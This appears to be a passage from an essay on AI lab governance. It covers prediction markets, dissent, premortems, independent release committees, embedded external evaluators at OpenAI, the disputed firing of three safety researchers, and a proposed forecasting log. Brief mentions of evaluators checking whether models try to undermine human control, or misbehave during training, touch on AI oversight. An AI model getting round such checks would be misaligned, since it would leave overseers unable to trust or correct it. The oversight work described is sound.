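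Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials company called Firm X, which an earlier version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) named as Koch Industries. Staff traded on matters such as sales, launch dates and demand for product features. Although the markets had few traders, weak incentives and participants who might have ulterior motives, they improved on the forecasts of the companies' experts, reducing the mean squared error by up to 25%. A 25% reduction would lower a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.15.

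The main flaw in Google's prediction markets was optimism. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that new employees were more optimistic than others, and that the optimistic bias was stronger on days when Google's shares were rising. A share price isn't a public claim, but this is some of the closest evidence that a technology company's public fortunes can affect its employees' private forecasts. Staff at a lab preparing to sell shares might be especially prone to this bias.

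The errors shrank over time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that experienced and successful traders bet against the biases, and that less skilled traders tended to leave. The traders didn't represent the whole company, though. Cowgill and colleagues reported that engineers and other quantitatively minded employees were more likely to take part and to do well.

Whether these markets succeeded depends on their purpose. A 2015 Marginal Revolution post was titled *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well*. The economist Robin Hanson, a longtime advocate of prediction markets, replied that it depends on what "worked" means, because the companies had discontinued them, as Information Transfer Economics (2015) recounted. Perhaps executives didn't value the accuracy enough to pay for it, or didn't like seeing their staff bet against their plans. But Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) noted in *Prediction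 Markets in The Corporate Setting* that Google had started a new internal market.

A prediction market would be least useful for the question a lab most needs answered, which is whether a model will cause a catastrophe. That contract might take years to pay out, and people would have little reason to buy it because after a catastrophe they might be dead or no longer care about the money. Contracts on nearer events, such as whether an outside tester will break a particular safeguard this month, would work better. People who could influence the result would have to stay out of the market.

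### Assigned and sincere dissent

Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan, whether or not that person opposes it. These organizations hope that colleagues will look harder at evidence they would otherwise dismiss, and that nobody will have to risk their career by objecting.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether an assigned objector works as well as a real one. In one experiment, each participant discussed how much compensation an injured person should get. Two of the other group members appeared to agree with the participant that it should be low, while a third, person B, either agreed or argued for a high award. The researchers had scripted these contributions, and person B made the same arguments whether B seemed to believe them or seemed to be playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request, as Spirituality & Health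 (2018) describes. Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view, whereas those who had faced sincere dissent showed more divergent thinking.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues measured the quantity and quality of solutions from groups that had either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. Groups with the sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of the advocates. Even an advocate who believed the assigned argument was less effective, which suggests that assigning someone to dissent weakens the effect of the dissent.

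One explanation is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending, according to *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist. The interview also says that a majority gets much of its power from unanimity, so one objector can free others to speak even if that objector is wrong.

In research on self-persuasion, people who argue an assigned position come to believe it a little, so a devil's advocate who spends a month arguing against release may become partly sincere. Nemeth's experiments were too short to show this. Even then, colleagues might still discount the argument because they remember that it was assigned.

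Assigned dissent may be better than none, and some forms seem better than others. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared using a devil's advocate with dialectical inquiry, in which people develop a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Among 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to reach a plan. A lab in a race might drop the practice because of that delay.

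A lab would do better to find someone who already doubts that a model is ready and give that person time to speak in the meeting where leaders decide. But a lab that hires people who share its outlook may not have such a person. None of these experiments tested whether dissent made probability estimates more accurate.

### Imagining the failure in advance

In a premortem, a technique associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, people imagine that a project has already failed and write down why. This lets staff name problems without seeming disloyal. It could counter both the filtering of evidence and the embarrassment of doubting a product that executives have praised in public.

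The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But that study, *Back to the Future*, was about the kind of explanations people gave, not whether they were correct. People wrote longer explanations, with more specific events, when told an outcome was certain. Whether the outcome was in the past or the future made little difference.

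Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the technique more directly by asking 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing its weaknesses. This could help an overconfident team, but lower confidence isn't necessarily more accurate, and a team that was already realistic could become too alarmed. It is therefore safer to use a premortem to find things to test than to estimate a plan's chance of success.

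### Judging the reasoning or the result

If a lab punishes people whenever a release goes badly, those who approved it have a strong reason to keep defending it. Judging them instead on how carefully they reasoned makes them more willing to admit a mistake and less likely to commit further to a failing decision.

Most people find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions to students along with how they had turned out. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision as better when the patient lived, although they knew the physician had the same information either way. Yet students who were asked about it said that outcomes shouldn't count.

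Judging a decision by its outcome would be a serious mistake at a lab. If a lab with a 5% cut-off releases a model with an honestly estimated risk of 6%, there is a 94% chance that nothing terrible will happen, and the people who approved the release will then seem to have decided well even though they exceeded the cut-off.

People judged only on their reasoning can learn to write thoughtful memos without becoming more accurate. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their results, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The forecasters got frequent feedback on many questions, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the experiments behind Lerner and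 Tetlock's advice. Those who answered for their reasoning, however, were better at sharing knowledge that others could use.

A lab could use both methods, scoring staff on forecasts that resolve often, such as whether a model will pass next month's security test, and reviewing their reasoning on catastrophic risk, where results are too rare to learn much from.

### Taking the release decision away from spokespeople

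If the people who argue a lab's case in public have no vote on release, any confidence they talk themselves into can affect the decision only indirectly. The people who do decide also have less to lose by changing course, since they made no public promises.

Banks provide some evidence that fresh decision-makers help. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. After turnover among senior managers, banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. This fits the idea that managers find it hard to give up on loans they approved. But new managers also have a selfish reason to write off old loans quickly, because they can blame the losses on their predecessors and look better the next year. New leaders at a lab might cancel a good model for the same reason.

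After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, investigators gave it similar advice. They recommended an independent technical authority that would control exceptions to safety requirements and have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Their reasoning applies equally to an AI lab with a launch date, though a recommendation isn't evidence that the arrangement works.

A release committee could include the heads of safety testing and security and some board members, none of whom would give interviews about the model. It would need the power to refuse a release, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks.

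Even a committee with a veto could fail without anyone noticing if the chief executive appoints its members, sets their pay and decides what they see. Members would also hear the company's publicity like everyone else. Separating the people who speak for a lab from those who make its decisions has drawbacks too. The people who speak for a lab often know the most about its customers and competitors, so excluding them can leave decisions less informed, and they may make careless promises if somebody else has to keep them.

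### Outside review with inside access

Outside reviewers can catch both self-persuasion and filtered reporting because they haven't made the lab's public promises and can compare its claims with its internal evidence. They can also give a lab a reason not to overstate its case, as METR did when it compared Anthropic's public and private estimates of how fast AI was speeding up research. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

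Labs have given reviewers more access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. This was much better than in the autumn, when Anthropic made heavy cuts. But METR had negotiated the right to disclose those cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

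Reviews can also arrive too late to affect decisions. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November. In May, it had updated its review of the February report to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. The update was a useful correction to the record, but it couldn't have affected a decision the company had made in February.

OpenAI's new programme could put reviewers closer to the decision. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, sets narrower terms than that and names four organizations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

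| Organization | What it will do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to undermine human control | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
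| Transluce | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; no public results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's commitment.

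The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most here. Release decisions concern models that OpenAI hasn't yet released, so the public would learn nothing about them from Transluce before the decision. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It isn't taking payment for the pilot, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, but it may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable.

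OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but it could also delay publication of an awkward finding until after a launch. Even prompt, candid findings may change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such reviews "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in actual decisions.

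### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

All of these practices need people inside a lab who are willing to say what they know. The OpenAI employees who worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation included Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact, and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI dismissed both of them around the start of October 2026, for reasons that are in dispute, along with Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases.

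OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and didn't link the dismissals to METR.

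In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms.

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation was without precedent, and OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along.
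- **Wang** said that OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email. The letter says that the company had granted this access for recruiting, that Wang had asked for its removal, and that Wang reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to human monitors. The letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

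The disagreement over METR is narrower than it looks, because Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated, not to the fact that he did. That could describe a real breach of confidentiality, a pretext, or an honest misunderstanding of rules that were still changing. To tell which, outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy in force when he sent them, and how OpenAI had treated others who did the same. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company wouldn't be more specific. It may have had legal or privacy reasons, but without more detail its account is no easier to check than the researchers'.

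The researchers also said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because colleagues react to what they think happened. If employees can't tell which conduct was the problem, careful ones may avoid anything similar, including frank conversations with outside reviewers. But the claim comes from people who had just left and had an interest in the dispute, and no public survey or count of internal complaints supports it. OpenAI could test it by comparing how many concerns staff raised before and after October.

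Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four organizations it chose in November. Auditors' access was narrower than Altman had promised, but no public evidence connects this to the dismissals.

Some of the November terms could discourage dissent. NPR reported that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but in that case too the company learns who is talking.

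California's SB 53 gives some protection by barring labs from retaliating against employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It also requires large labs to run an anonymous reporting channel. But the law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so it might not protect an employee who tells METR too much. Under the letter's proposal, OpenAI would set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which would protect staff who follow the rules and make real breaches easier to prove.

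### A test that a lab could run

A lab could find out whether its public claims affect its private forecasts by keeping a log for each major release.

| When | What goes into the log |
|---|---|
| Before anyone drafts a claim | Private forecasts on ten questions from five future spokespeople and five comparable colleagues, plus all test results so far |
| When the lab speaks | The exact claim, the speaker and the date |
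| A few days later, before any new test results | A second set of forecasts from the same ten people |
| When the lab decides | The decision, who made it and the probability they relied on |
| After 90 days | What happened on each question |

The log can show whether a public claim affected a decision only if the claim came first, for example in an interview or a preview for investors. If a lab makes claims only on launch day, the log can show an effect only on forecasts about its next model.

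The main measure is the change in spokespeople's forecasts between the two rounds minus the change in their colleagues' forecasts. If spokespeople become more optimistic relative to their colleagues, and nobody has learned anything new about the model, speaking publicly is the likely cause.

Based on the debating study, the shift to look for is about 0.14 in log-odds. If each person's average answer also drifts for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two groups of five has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(2/5), or about 0.19, for each release. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, the lab needs about 7.85 × (0.19/0.14)² releases, or roughly 15. Meta launched or opened at least five models between April and October 2026, so a lab releasing models at that rate could finish in about a year and a half. If the drift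 were twice as large, the test would need nearly 60 releases, and several labs would have to pool their logs.

Comparing Brier scores is much less sensitive. If the colleagues are perfectly calibrated and the spokespeople's probabilities are off by d on events that happen a fraction f of the time, about 31 × f(1 − f)/d² independent questions are needed to detect the difference.

| How often the events happen | Spokespeople's error | Questions needed | Releases, at ten questions each |
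|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 point | 23,000 | 2,300 |
| 50% | 3.6 points | 6,000 | 600 |
| 70% | 20 points | 165 | 17 |

Brier scores could therefore reveal gross overconfidence within a few years, but they could never reveal a shift as small as the debaters'. Even 17 releases is optimistic, because ten questions about the same model aren't really independent. The lab should still compute the scores, since a group's forecasts can stay the same between the two rounds and be badly wrong in both.

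Several things could produce a misleading result:

- **Optimists may become spokespeople.** Measuring change instead of level removes much of this problem. Drawing lots between equally qualified speakers would remove more.
- **Spokespeople hear different things.** A reporter's question or a customer's complaint is new evidence. Everyone should list what they have learned since the first round.
- **The decision changes the outcome.** If an alarming forecast leads the lab to add safeguards, nothing goes wrong and the forecast looks foolish. The questions should ask what would happen if the lab released the model with a specified set of safeguards. A model the lab never releases can't be scored, although its forecasts can still show a shift.
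- **People may write for the record.** Spokespeople might match their private answers to their public ones to look consistent, or in case of a subpoena. An outside organization could hold the log, and a small prize for accuracy might help.
- **Everyone may shift together.** Colleagues hear the company's claims too, and if they become just as optimistic as the speakers, the difference between the groups will be zero. Half of the questions should therefore cover subjects that the claim doesn't mention, so that the lab can see whether answers move only where it has made a public case.
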